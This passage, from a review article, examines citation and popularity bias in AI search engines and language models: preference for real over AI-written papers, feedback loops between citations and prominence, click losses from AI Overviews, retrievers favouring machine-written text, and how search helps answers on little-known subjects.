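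As real papers became rarer, models cited them more often when they appeared. The average rate rose from 33% to 63%, and the strongest model's rate reached 92%. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, with the rest going to AI-written text, because real papers made up only 8.3% of the final collection. Their share of citations was still almost twice their share of the collection.

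Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the rising rate to competition. If a model prefers real papers by a constant amount, a real paper is more likely to be cited in a panel with two real rivals than in one with seven. They tested this within single rounds by comparing how often the same paper was cited in panels that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. Each additional real rival lowered a paper's chance of being cited by up to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For two models, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

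This supports the mechanism but does not explain the whole increase, as the researchers acknowledge. Texts from later rounds were also cited less often when shown, about 28% of the time compared with 40% for those from the first round, which may mean that they were worse. Preferring real papers to AI-written ones may simply be sensible.

### Is a preference without status cues popularity bias?

The models were not shown which papers were prominent, so a concentration of citations alone doesn't show popularity bias. The concentration would reflect popularity bias if the models had learned in training which papers, or kinds of paper, people usually cite. All 120 papers were public, and the models may well have been trained on them and on papers that cite them.

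GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when eleven models paraphrased every title and abstract, with a correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 for the four cleanest sets of paraphrases. This suggests that the models were not simply matching familiar wording. GPT-5 mini's preferences also followed the abstracts when the researchers gave them different invented authors and positions in the panels. Content explained about 90% of the variation in its preferences, and the invented names and years explained about 5%. Most of that 5% came from the surnames, which carried no information about the papers.

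A model might still recognise a paraphrased paper from its ideas. Different models' preferences correlated at 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for model-written texts, which nobody had cited. This fits the view that models learned a consensus about the real literature, but it could also happen if the model-written texts were more alike, with fewer differences for the models to agree on.

The preference might also reflect relevance. Models tended to favour papers about core methods and theory over applications. For example, they favoured "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and avoided a paper about 3D object detection. That seems reasonable for a general review of knowledge distillation. The experts shared this tendency only weakly, but their results are the least reliable part of the study.

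The researchers leave open whether the models absorbed a consensus or independently judge what a citable paper looks like. A useful test would be to compare the models' favourites with the papers' real citation counts. If the favourites were already cited more, this would be evidence of a learned popularity bias that hiding the counts does not remove. If they weren't, papers that suit the models' shared preferences would gain citations whatever people thought of them, which would be a new kind of prominence. The retrievers that Valentini and colleagues tested also favoured a type of document.

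### What authors who use AI cite

Laboratory tests measure which papers models suggest, but authors can ignore the suggestions. Kusumegi and colleagues studied what authors actually cited, using 2.1 million papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector on human-written abstracts and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them, and treated an author as an AI user from the first paper the detector flagged. They then compared changes in these authors' references with changes in the references of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

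AI users became 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect was not statistically significant in SSRN, the social science collection. Their references were on average 0.38 years newer and had 2.3% fewer citations. The researchers conclude that AI leads scientists to more diverse work instead of reinforcing the established canon.

The 2.3% difference in citations is too small to show much broadening, because younger papers have had less time to collect citations. If papers gather citations at a steady rate for ten years, a paper 0.38 years younger would have 3.8% fewer, which is more than the difference observed. The figures are better evidence that AI users did not shift towards famous work.

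This still matters because the memory tests give reason to expect a shift. If a chatbot supplied one reference in ten, and these papers had twice as many citations as the ones they replaced, the average on the logarithmic scale that Kusumegi and colleagues used would rise by about 7%. Either authors took few references from a model's memory, or something else offset the effect.

The first explanation seems likely, since the detector looks for AI-written abstracts, and someone who asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract may choose references as before. The researchers also say they can't establish cause, because authors who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that affect what they cite. The data end before reasoning models and research agents became common, so today's users may well delegate more of the search for papers to AI.

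Invented references probably don't explain the result either. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only citations it could confirm as real. Models tend to invent references where the real papers are less well known, so excluding invented references should, if anything, make the papers AI users cite seem better known.

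Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age, format and fame of the references, but these measures don't show whether different authors' lists are becoming more alike. If models suggest the same less famous papers to everyone, each author's list could become more varied while the field reads a narrower set. The agreement between models in the knowledge-distillation experiment makes this plausible. This effect might also help reconcile Kusumegi and colleagues' findings with those of Hao, Xu and colleagues, who concluded in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science.

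## Whether being cited leads to more citations

If language models keep recommending the same papers, those papers will collect more citations, and the next model or search engine may rank them higher as a result, which would be a Matthew effect. Most of the evidence so far can't show this effect because it measures how unequal citations are at one moment. Huang and colleagues, for example, write that biases compound between choosing sources and summarising them, but this happens within a single answer, and later answers could repeat the same bias without increasing it.

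A Matthew effect requires that being cited brings a source something, such as readers, links from other websites or mentions in models' training data, that in turn leads to more citations.

### When a lead grows

In the simplest model of such a loop, the chance of getting the next citation depends on how many citations a source already has:

*P*(next citation goes to source *i*) = *cᵢ*^γ / (*c₁*^γ + *c₂*^γ + … + *cₙ*^γ)

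Here *cᵢ* is the number of citations source *i* has, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly past citations count. Suppose a gardening magazine has 40 citations and a nursery has 10, and they compete for the next ten. For simplicity, the chances in the table stay fixed over those ten citations.

| γ | Expected split of the next ten | New totals | Magazine's total divided by nursery's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 to 3.3 | 46.7 and 13.3 | 3.5 (was 4) |
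| 1 | 8 to 2 | 48 and 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.4 to 0.6 | 49.4 and 10.6 | 4.7 |

The magazine's relative lead over the nursery shrinks when γ is below 1, stays the same when γ equals 1, and grows when γ is above 1. The magazine gains more citations than the nursery in every row, so a source can gain the most citations without its relative lead growing.

Luck can also lead to one source being cited far more than an equally good one. If both start with one citation and γ is 1, every final split of citations between them is equally likely, including very lopsided ones.

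*Local network growth* (2026) explains how being cited leads to more citations even when nobody compares citation counts. People who find pages by following links produce this pattern because more links lead to a well-linked page.

A page that is consistently better than others can keep being cited even if its earlier citations have no effect. Chen and Koudas tried to predict which page ChatGPT's model would cite for a question in the last 30 days of their study. How well a page matched the question explained 0.6% of the choice. Adding the page's earlier citations for other questions raised this to 5.5%, and adding those for the same question raised it to 19.2%. But they attribute the repeated citations to the page's position in the engine's own search, which could stay high even if the page had never been cited.

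### The same paper in two journals

To show that prominence itself brings citations, researchers need to compare sources of equal quality but unequal standing. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) did this with papers that authors had published twice. They searched a large citation database for pairs of papers in different journals with the same title, first author and number of references. They kept the 4,532 pairs whose journals had different impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

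The copy in the higher-impact journal received 11.9 citations on average, compared with 6.33 for the other copy. It had more citations in 43.6% of pairs, fewer in 22.2%, and the same number in the rest, mostly because nobody had cited either copy. The gap remained after adjusting for differences between fields, although mathematics was an exception, with averages of 5.00 and 5.05.

The matching method produces some false pairs, as the researchers acknowledge, because one author may have written two different papers with the same title and placed the better one in the better journal. But false pairs would have to be common to explain a nearly twofold gap. The effect also reinforces itself, because a paper's citations count towards its journal's impact factor, and scientists consult impact factors when they decide where to publish.

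Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, tested how seeing a paper's citation count affects people's opinion of it. They surveyed 9,380 authors about references in their own papers, and a random 15% of the forms included the reference's citation count and rank. Seeing the count lowered respondents' opinions of papers in the less-cited half but had no substantial effect for the more-cited half. So the citation gap could widen because people think less of little-cited papers when they see the counts. The experiment measured opinions, not later citations.

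### The earlier dispute over web search

Researchers argued about the same feedback loop twenty years ago, when search engines began ranking pages by their links. Google's PageRank gives a page a high score if many well-linked pages link to it. People click on the top results and link to some of them, which could raise those pages further.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20% of pages with the most links gained over 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. The top group's large share doesn't show a widening lead, because those pages grew more slowly, relative to the links they already had, than the next 20%. The bottom group's lack of growth is better evidence that unknown pages stay unknown.

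Their main argument was theoretical. They combined data on how often people click on each search position with data on how PageRank scores are distributed:

clicks ∝ rank^(−3/2) and rank ∝ PageRank^(−3/2), so clicks ∝ PageRank^(9/4)

If everyone found pages through search, a page with ten times the PageRank would get about 178 times the clicks, compared with ten times if people only followed links at random. Cho and Roy calculated that a good new page would also take 66 times longer to become popular.

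This assumes that everyone types the same query and sees the same results in the same order. *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) compared links with traffic for 28,164 web pages. Over part of the range, traffic grew roughly as the number of links raised to the power 0.8, so pages with ten times the links had only about six times the traffic.

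Fortunato and colleagues explain this by the variety of people's queries. A narrow search may match only a dozen pages, so even a page with hardly any links could come first. When they added the real variation in the number of matching pages to a model like Cho and Roy's, the model reproduced the traffic data well.

McCurley, in *Income Inequality in the Attention Economy*, also concluded that search engines spread attention more evenly than general browsing did, although the most popular sites were gaining a slightly larger share over time. McCurley worked at Google, but Fortunato and colleagues did not. They also measured the traffic that Cho and Roy only modelled, so their case is stronger than Cho and Roy's, although their data came from users of one browser toolbar.

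Query fan-out might spread AI citations in the same way, unless the model adds brands it already knows to its searches, as ChatGPT's did.

### Do AI citations bring readers?

For AI search, researchers have good measurements only of the step from citations to clicks. They still mostly assume the later steps, in which clicks lead to links or training text, and those lead to new citations.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. These adults clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The 1% covers only the first three sources, so it is probably a little too low.

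In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data and found that the drop in clicks remained after they controlled for the query's wording and length and for each person's habits. They warn that observational data can't establish cause.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,065 people used a browser extension for two weeks early this year. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews without leaving a gap on the page. On searches that would have triggered an Overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks per search to outside websites without it and 0.38 with it. Clicks fell most for the first three results, and they fell only when the Overview was at the top of the page.

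In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an Overview, the citations bring about three clicks per 100 searches, while the Overview removes 23 clicks. Other searches may not bring many readers either. UCLA Anderson Review cites a SparkToro analysis which found that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website.

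Even heavily cited websites can lose readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search-engine visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones, and by 4.82% relative to the French ones in a similar comparison. Something else could have affected English-language readers at the same time, but the fall is in the same direction as the experiment's result.

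Reddit may be a case where being cited leads to more citations. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe another team's research, which found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. New comments give engines more text to cite, so this is the closest the evidence comes to showing such an effect.

A rough calculation suggests that, for most pages, clicks from citations lead to few further citations. Suppose citations in AI Overviews supply 8% of a page's visitors, and the page gets 10% more of these citations. Suppose also, generously, that links grow in proportion to visitors and citations grow in proportion to links. The extra citations bring 0.8% more visitors and so 0.8% more citations, which bring another 0.06%, and so on, for a total gain of about 10.9%. The calculation leaves out ordinary search, where the new links could also raise the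 page's rank and bring more visitors.

But AI Overviews probably weaken that older loop, because they reduce clicks most for the pages at the top of the results. The click data are also evidence against Carragher and Carley's scenario, in which news traffic follows AI citations.

### Do links and text bring more citations?

Links could plausibly raise a page's chance of being cited. Xu and colleagues note that Google says AI Overviews draw their citations from "top web results", and links have long helped pages rank in ordinary search. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages with more links also had more citations from Gemini, but the researchers counted the links after Gemini had cited the pages. Agarwal and Sen mention a feedback loop between AI Overviews and ordinary rankings only as a possibility. None of these researchers counted the links that a page gained after an engine cited it, so it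 is an assumption that citations lead to more links.

Being cited could also lead to more citations through training, but this is harder to observe. If people publish text written with AI, the names in it could enter the next model's training data and make that model more likely to search for them. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that a model's familiarity with a brand helps that brand, but they did not study how models become familiar with brands. The recursion experiment in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* doesn't test the effect of training, because the models stayed the same while the collection of papers grew.

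### Leads that expire

A loop also needs time to work, and many citations don't last long. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (2026) found that on time-sensitive questions, the relative frequency of cited pages roughly halved with every 39 days of age. At that rate, engines would cite a page nearly four months old about an eighth as often as a new one. If a page's chance of being cited rose in proportion to its past citations (γ = 1), it would have to double those citations every 39 days to offset this decline.

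Part of this decline may reflect how many new pages exist about recent events. But citations also turn over outside news. In Chen and Koudas's study of internet providers, ChatGPT's citations in two fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14% of their variation.

Individual newspaper articles are too short-lived to gain more citations from being cited, but the newspaper could still benefit because it keeps publishing new ones. This is a reason to track pages and websites separately.

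*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* describes an experiment in which researchers published 27 articles, queried ten AI search platforms every day for 15 days and deleted the articles on day 11. Citations then fell but did not stop, and the chatbot Doubao was still citing deleted articles at the end. Cached copies or a slow index probably explain the remaining citations. Either would help a page stay among the cited sources but not gain new citations.

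### Simulating the loop

Simulations can model the whole cycle in which citations lead to more citations, but only by assuming the steps that nobody has measured. In *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025), language models played researchers who searched for papers, wrote new ones and cited what they had found. In the standard version, a few papers became highly cited. The study also ran one version with all citation counts hidden and another with papers recommended at random.

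Random recommendations weakened the rich-get-richer pattern more than hiding citation counts did. This suggests that the search step, which kept returning highly cited papers, mattered more than any tendency of the models to favor high counts. The result depends on how the researchers built their recommendation system, and commercial engines may rank differently.

### The data that would decide

Researchers would need to follow the same pages for a year or more, recording when each page gained citations, visitors and links. They should also ask each question more than once on each occasion since, as Mehri and colleagues point out, at least two draws are needed to tell real change from noise. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice, the source overlap was 0.78 for ordinary Google results but only 0.46 for Gemini. An overlap of 0.46 between Gemini answers from two different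 months could therefore mean that nothing had changed.

With these records, researchers could estimate γ directly, but it would still be hard to tell whether a page is cited often because it is better or because it was cited before. Random variation could help separate these causes. Engines often cite different pages when they answer the same question again, so some pages get extra early citations by luck. If those pages later received more citations than others that had ranked equally well, the early citations would be the likely cause. Search companies have the logs to test this with real users, but outsiders mostly see answers that no member of the public has read.

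The UK's competition authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google uses their content in AI Overviews, which could provide another test. If some publishers opted out and their ordinary search rankings then fell compared with those of similar publishers that stayed in, this would be evidence that AI citations help pages to rank. To test whether citations also have an effect through training, researchers could compare a model with its successor and check whether websites that the first model often cited became more familiar to the second than similar websites that the first rarely cited.

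## Whether well-known sources give better answers

A search system that favours well-known sources could still serve its users well if those sources are more accurate than the ones it leaves out. But if it leaves out obscure pages, it may have little to offer someone who asks about an obscure subject. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from audits of what AI engines cite, and the evidence on obscure subjects mostly from tests of what language models know and how much search adds.

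### Reputation as a sign of reliability

A search engine can't verify most of the claims on a page, so it relies on signs that are easier to check, such as links. Someone who links to a gardening guide has usually read part of it and found it useful, so links from a thousand unrelated sites amount to a thousand weak recommendations. Reputation also gives publishers a reason to be accurate, since a national magazine that gives dangerous advice about herbicides can lose readers and advertisers. An anonymous site has less reason to be careful because it can reappear under a new name.

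Links and reputation are both imperfect signs of a source's quality. People often link to a page because it already ranks first, so those links add little independent information. A magazine can also deserve its reputation for garden design and still be unreliable about moss.

There is little direct evidence on obscure sites because the credibility ratings auditors use mostly cover established outlets. AI-written text is easier to study because a detector can score any page, even one with few readers.

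### AI-written pages among the citations

Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in their audit, and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector. About 16% of the pages appeared to be AI-written. The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 news-site articles that journalists had identified as AI-written, while wrongly flagging none of 200 texts that people had written before 2022. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages in the audit, the true share would be about 23%.

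Most of the AI-written pages were on rarely cited sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but had only 2.9% of those pages. If they also supplied 23.8% of the pages the detector could read, about 2% of their pages were AI-written, compared with 20% elsewhere. The real gap is probably smaller, because engines cite the same Wikipedia article many times and the detector couldn't read videos. But even if the top 25 supplied only 10% of the readable pages, the shares would be about 5% and 17%.

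The engines that cited less popular sites in Zhang and colleagues' popularity audit also cited more AI-written pages in this audit.

| Engine | Median Tranco rank of cited sites (Zhang and colleagues) | AI-written share of cited pages (Allaham and Diakopoulos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 7.3% |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 14.7% |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 27.8% |

The match between the two orders is some evidence that engines that use less popular sources also use more machine-written text. However, with only four engines, the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the audits used different questions.

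The audit did not check whether the pages were accurate, so it can't show that the answers were worse. An AI-written page can be accurate, since a nursery owner might use a chatbot to turn sound notes into readable text. Well-known sites also had AI-written pages, and those with the most included Reddit, the US government's archive of medical papers and the Times of India. The detector flagged no pages on 72% of the sites it could read, although many of those sites had only one or two pages in the sample.

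An engine could also avoid AI-written pages by testing for them directly instead of using popularity as a proxy. Blocking the 35 sites with the most flagged pages would have removed only a quarter of all flagged pages. The engine would have to score pages individually, with detectors that still miss many AI-written ones.

### Retrievers that learn to prefer AI-written text

Some retrievers give AI-written pages an advantage before any question of reputation comes up. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. In each collection, human-written passages had counterparts that a language model had rewritten to keep the same meaning. The researchers looked at the top five results for each query and calculated:

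source preference = share of human-written passages − share of AI-written passages

Higher ranks counted for more. A score of −1 means that all five were AI-written, and 1 means that people wrote them all.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five preferred AI-written passages on all 14 collections, and the preference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 cases. The other eight, trained in other ways or on a wider mix of data, had mixed preferences.

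To check that the relevance labels were responsible, the researchers took three retrievers that had never been trained on such labels and trained them on MS MARCO. On that collection, SimCSE's preference went from 0.384 to −0.053, and Contriever's went from 0.280 to 0.012. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, got a similar result on a collection of scientific claims. They measured how well Contriever placed the right passage first. After training on MS MARCO, its score fell from 27.7 to 24.0 for human-written passages and rose from 22.7 to 31.0 for AI-written ones.

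Training sometimes reduced a retriever's preference for AI-written text. On the scientific claims, E5's preference was strong before training (20.3 against 5.3) and weaker afterwards (13.7 against 9.3). Contriever lost nearly all of its preference on one of Huang and colleagues' collections. So training on MS MARCO seems to replace whatever preference a retriever had with a modest one for AI-written text, a weaker effect than a uniform shift towards it.

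The two teams disagree about the cause. Huang and colleagues found that the passages people had marked as relevant were more predictable, word by word, than the rest of MS MARCO, and that AI-written passages are more predictable too. This resembles Valentini and colleagues' finding that retrievers learn to favour the type of document that annotators mark. But predictability explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retriever's own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance hardly better than chance. The effect of training is therefore much better established than that of predictability.

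Huang and colleagues also reduced the bias in two ways, by choosing irrelevant training passages that were as fluent as the relevant ones and by removing the embedding component that separates the two kinds.

Preferring the AI-written passage in these pairs should not make answers worse, because both passages had the same meaning. Answers could get worse when a fluent AI-written page competes with a less fluent but more accurate human one. If AI-written pages are mostly on little-known sites, ranking pages partly by reputation would partly correct for this.

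### What older models knew about rare subjects

The opposing argument starts from gaps in models' memory. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "long-tail knowledge" to cover little-known people and places, niche expertise, languages with little digital text, and sparsely documented history and culture.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count was rough, since only 60% of the documents sampled contained information relevant to the question.

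Two further tests suggest that the number of relevant documents caused the difference in accuracy. In the first, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing them substantially lowered accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The second tested whether questions with few relevant documents were simply harder, and found that people given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

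*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects.

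They then gave the models the top paragraph from a search of Wikipedia. This helped most on unpopular subjects, where a model with 2.7 billion parameters and search beat GPT-3 without it. For GPT-3, the overall gain was 7 percentage points, which was the net result of two larger changes:

| GPT-3 with a paragraph from Contriever | Share of questions | Top paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
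| Wrong without it, right with it | 17% | 88% |
| Right without it, wrong with it | 10% | 14% |
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

A bad paragraph could therefore make the model abandon a correct answer, mostly on questions about popular subjects. To avoid this, the researchers searched only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. This approach scored up to 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

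### What newer models know

Models' memory has improved a great deal since then. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated what a model has stored from what it can recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them with the subject and the answer reversed.

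GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much larger. Without reasoning before answering, the model recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised these figures by 20.1 and 11.3 points, which narrowed the gap from 21.3 to 12.5 points.

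Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so their results may not apply to subjects such as a nursery or a local club.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to give all the facts they could about a subject and checked the answers against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. They sorted 600 subjects into three groups by how many statements Wikidata has about each. Precision is the share of a model's claims that the reference pages supported, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the model gave.

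| Model | Measure | Low popularity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave less information about obscure subjects, but the information was almost as accurate. Some of the gap in recall probably comes from the prompt, which suggested listing 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and only five or ten for less popular ones. In a separate experiment, asking for more facts raised GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to 27.4%. The least popular group also wasn't very obscure, because every subject needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten statements in Wikidata.

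Models also often miss one of the answers when sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and found 1,094 questions with two documented answers. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The best models failed to give either answer on only 2–3% of questions, but even Kimi K3, which did best, gave both just 52.4% of the time. Models tended to recall the account that appeared in more documents.

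An engine that cites only the most prominent pages could repeat the same omission. The test is weaker evidence about obscure subjects, since a little-read page can be about someone as famous as Mother Teresa. The researchers also kept only answers they could confirm in authoritative sources, so the test doesn't show how often the discarded pages are right.

Other recent tests treat little-known subjects as a separate problem. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) covers 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, grouped into three tiers of popularity. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses little-known subjects to test web search because models often can't answer questions about them from memory.

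### How much it helps to find the right page

A simple calculation shows why search matters more for rare subjects. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when the system finds the right document, and relies on its memory otherwise:

accuracy = *f* × 0.9 + (1 − *f*) × *m*

Here *f* is the chance that the system finds the document, and *m* is the chance that the model is right from memory. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

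| Subject | Right from memory (*m*) | Document found (*f*) | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Rare | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Rare, but as easy to find | 20% | 90% | 83% |

Search adds 9 points of accuracy for the famous subject and 35 for the rare one, even though it finds the rare subject's document much less often. If the rare document were as easy to find, the accuracy gap between the two subjects would shrink from 34 points to 6. Each extra percentage point of *f* adds (0.9 − *m*) points of accuracy, which is 0.7 for the rare subject and 0.1 for the famous one. Failing to find the document therefore lowers accuracy seven times as much for the rare subject as for the famous one.

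The difference is smaller for models that remember more facts. Calderon and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning, knew about 79% of the rare facts and 95% of the popular ones. A document that yields the right answer 90% of the time would still help with rare subjects, but the model's memory would be more reliable for popular ones. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that search can worsen answers about popular subjects.

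The calculation overstates accuracy in one respect, because a model that finds the wrong document doesn't always fall back on its memory. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but 36.1% and 41.0% with two other tools. The questions were about facts that change quickly, not rare subjects, but the result suggests that a poor search can be worse than none. If a wrong document halved the chance of a correct answer from memory, accuracy in the first two rows of the table would fall to 85% and 50%.

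Studies of real rare subjects support the general pattern. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested whether models could match an ambiguous name to the right Wikipedia entry. Search improved one small reasoning model's results by 3.8% overall, but by 18.8% for subjects with little information in Wikidata. Failure to retrieve the right entry caused 72% of the remaining errors. The study also found that page views understate the problem, because a subject can have few views and still be well documented.

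*KARLA* (2026), a method that lets a model retrieve facts from a knowledge base, reached 78.6% accuracy on PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week. The test favours this method because the questions also came from a knowledge base. Ordinary retrievers are less reliable on such subjects, and Taghavi and colleagues argue that adding search can't close the gap with well-known subjects while retrievers have their own blind spots.

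Search can help a lot even when the subject isn't rare. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), it raised fact-checking accuracy by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model.

### Which questions gain from search

In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) found that search usually widened the gaps between popular and unpopular subjects, though it should narrow them if it helps rare subjects most. They asked two small models to write Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history from their titles, or the titles from the articles. They ran each model alone and with ten retrieved documents, then measured how closely the output matched the original wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

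Search raised the average score, but not equally for all articles. The researchers sorted the articles into four groups by popularity and compared the best-scoring group with the worst. With search, the gap on geography articles grew from 5.7 points to about 15 for one model and from 8.3 to between 16.8 and 20.8 for the other. Popularity produced larger gaps than the other three categories they tested on this task, which included the subject's age and its place in the alphabet.

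The published gaps don't show which groups gained, so a wider gap could mean that unpopular subjects fell further behind or that they overtook popular ones. A reversal seems to have occurred when one of the models wrote titles for geography articles using BM25 retrieval. The gap between popularity groups shrank from 24.8 to 13.9 points, although the groups' gains differed by as much as 36.7 points. This is possible only if a group that started at least 22.8 points behind another finished at least 11.9 points ahead of it.

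The geography test had only 144 queries, or about 36 per group. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points between the best and worst of four equal groups, so the gaps without search may be mostly noise. The larger gaps with search are harder to explain by chance.

The task also differs from question answering. The prompt presented the retrieved articles as examples to follow, and the geography articles averaged 65 words. Short Wikipedia articles about villages or rivers often follow a standard pattern, which a model can copy without gaining any information about the place. Some of the gains may therefore reflect how formulaic a group's articles are. Dehghan and McDonald's results show that a higher average score doesn't mean everyone benefits equally, but they are weak evidence about whether search helps people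 learn about obscure subjects.

### When prominence helps and when it hurts

The arguments for and against favoring well-known sites are compatible because they mostly apply to different questions. Thousands of pages cover common lawn moss, so an engine can leave out unknown sites and still answer questions about it, and doing so will probably remove some bad advice. But if a small nursery has the only good page on a rare moss, the same policy would exclude that page.

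Suppose, for example, that favouring prominent sites raises the chance that a retrieved document yields a correct answer from 90% to 95%, but lowers the chance of finding a document about a rare subject from 50% to 30%. By the earlier formula, accuracy rises from 89% to 93.5% on the famous subject and falls from 55% to 42.5% on the rare one. The policy would look successful in an audit that mostly covered famous subjects.

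Even a mediocre page can help with a rare subject. If documents about it led to the right answer only 60% of the time, the model would still be right 40% of the time with search, compared with 20% from memory. But this comparison treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. A model that admits it doesn't know may be safer than one that repeats an unreliable page, especially on health, where Allaham and Diakopoulos found the highest share of AI-written citations (16.3%).

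A system can also favour well-known publishers without neglecting little-known subjects, because some prominent sites, such as Wikipedia, cover them. Nearly all the tests of rare knowledge depend on Wikipedia. PopQA's subjects and the facts tested by Calderon and colleagues have Wikipedia pages, and Mallen and colleagues searched only Wikipedia. These studies are good evidence that systems should retrieve pages about rare subjects, but they don't show that those pages need to come from little-known publishers.

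The reference pages in *Beyond Questions* suggest that smaller sites add information. The web search for 10,000 random Wikipedia subjects returned pages from 36,346 sites. Wikipedia and Wikidata supplied 21% of the pages, and no other site supplied more than 3%. On average, a language model extracted 17 facts per subject from the Wikipedia article and 94 from excerpts of the other pages, though many of the 94 probably repeat one another. In a check of 500 subjects, the researchers' verification step confirmed 56% of the web facts and 91% of the Wikipedia facts. Giordano and Razniewski attribute most of this difference to the verification step missing the relevant passages and to off-topic web results, so 56% is not a fair estimate of the sites' accuracy.

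## Whether diversity-aware retrieval corrects the bias

Repairs to embeddings and indexes, such as ARGUS, try to make pages about little-known subjects easier to find. Diversity-aware retrieval takes the candidates the retriever has already found and changes which of them the language model reads.

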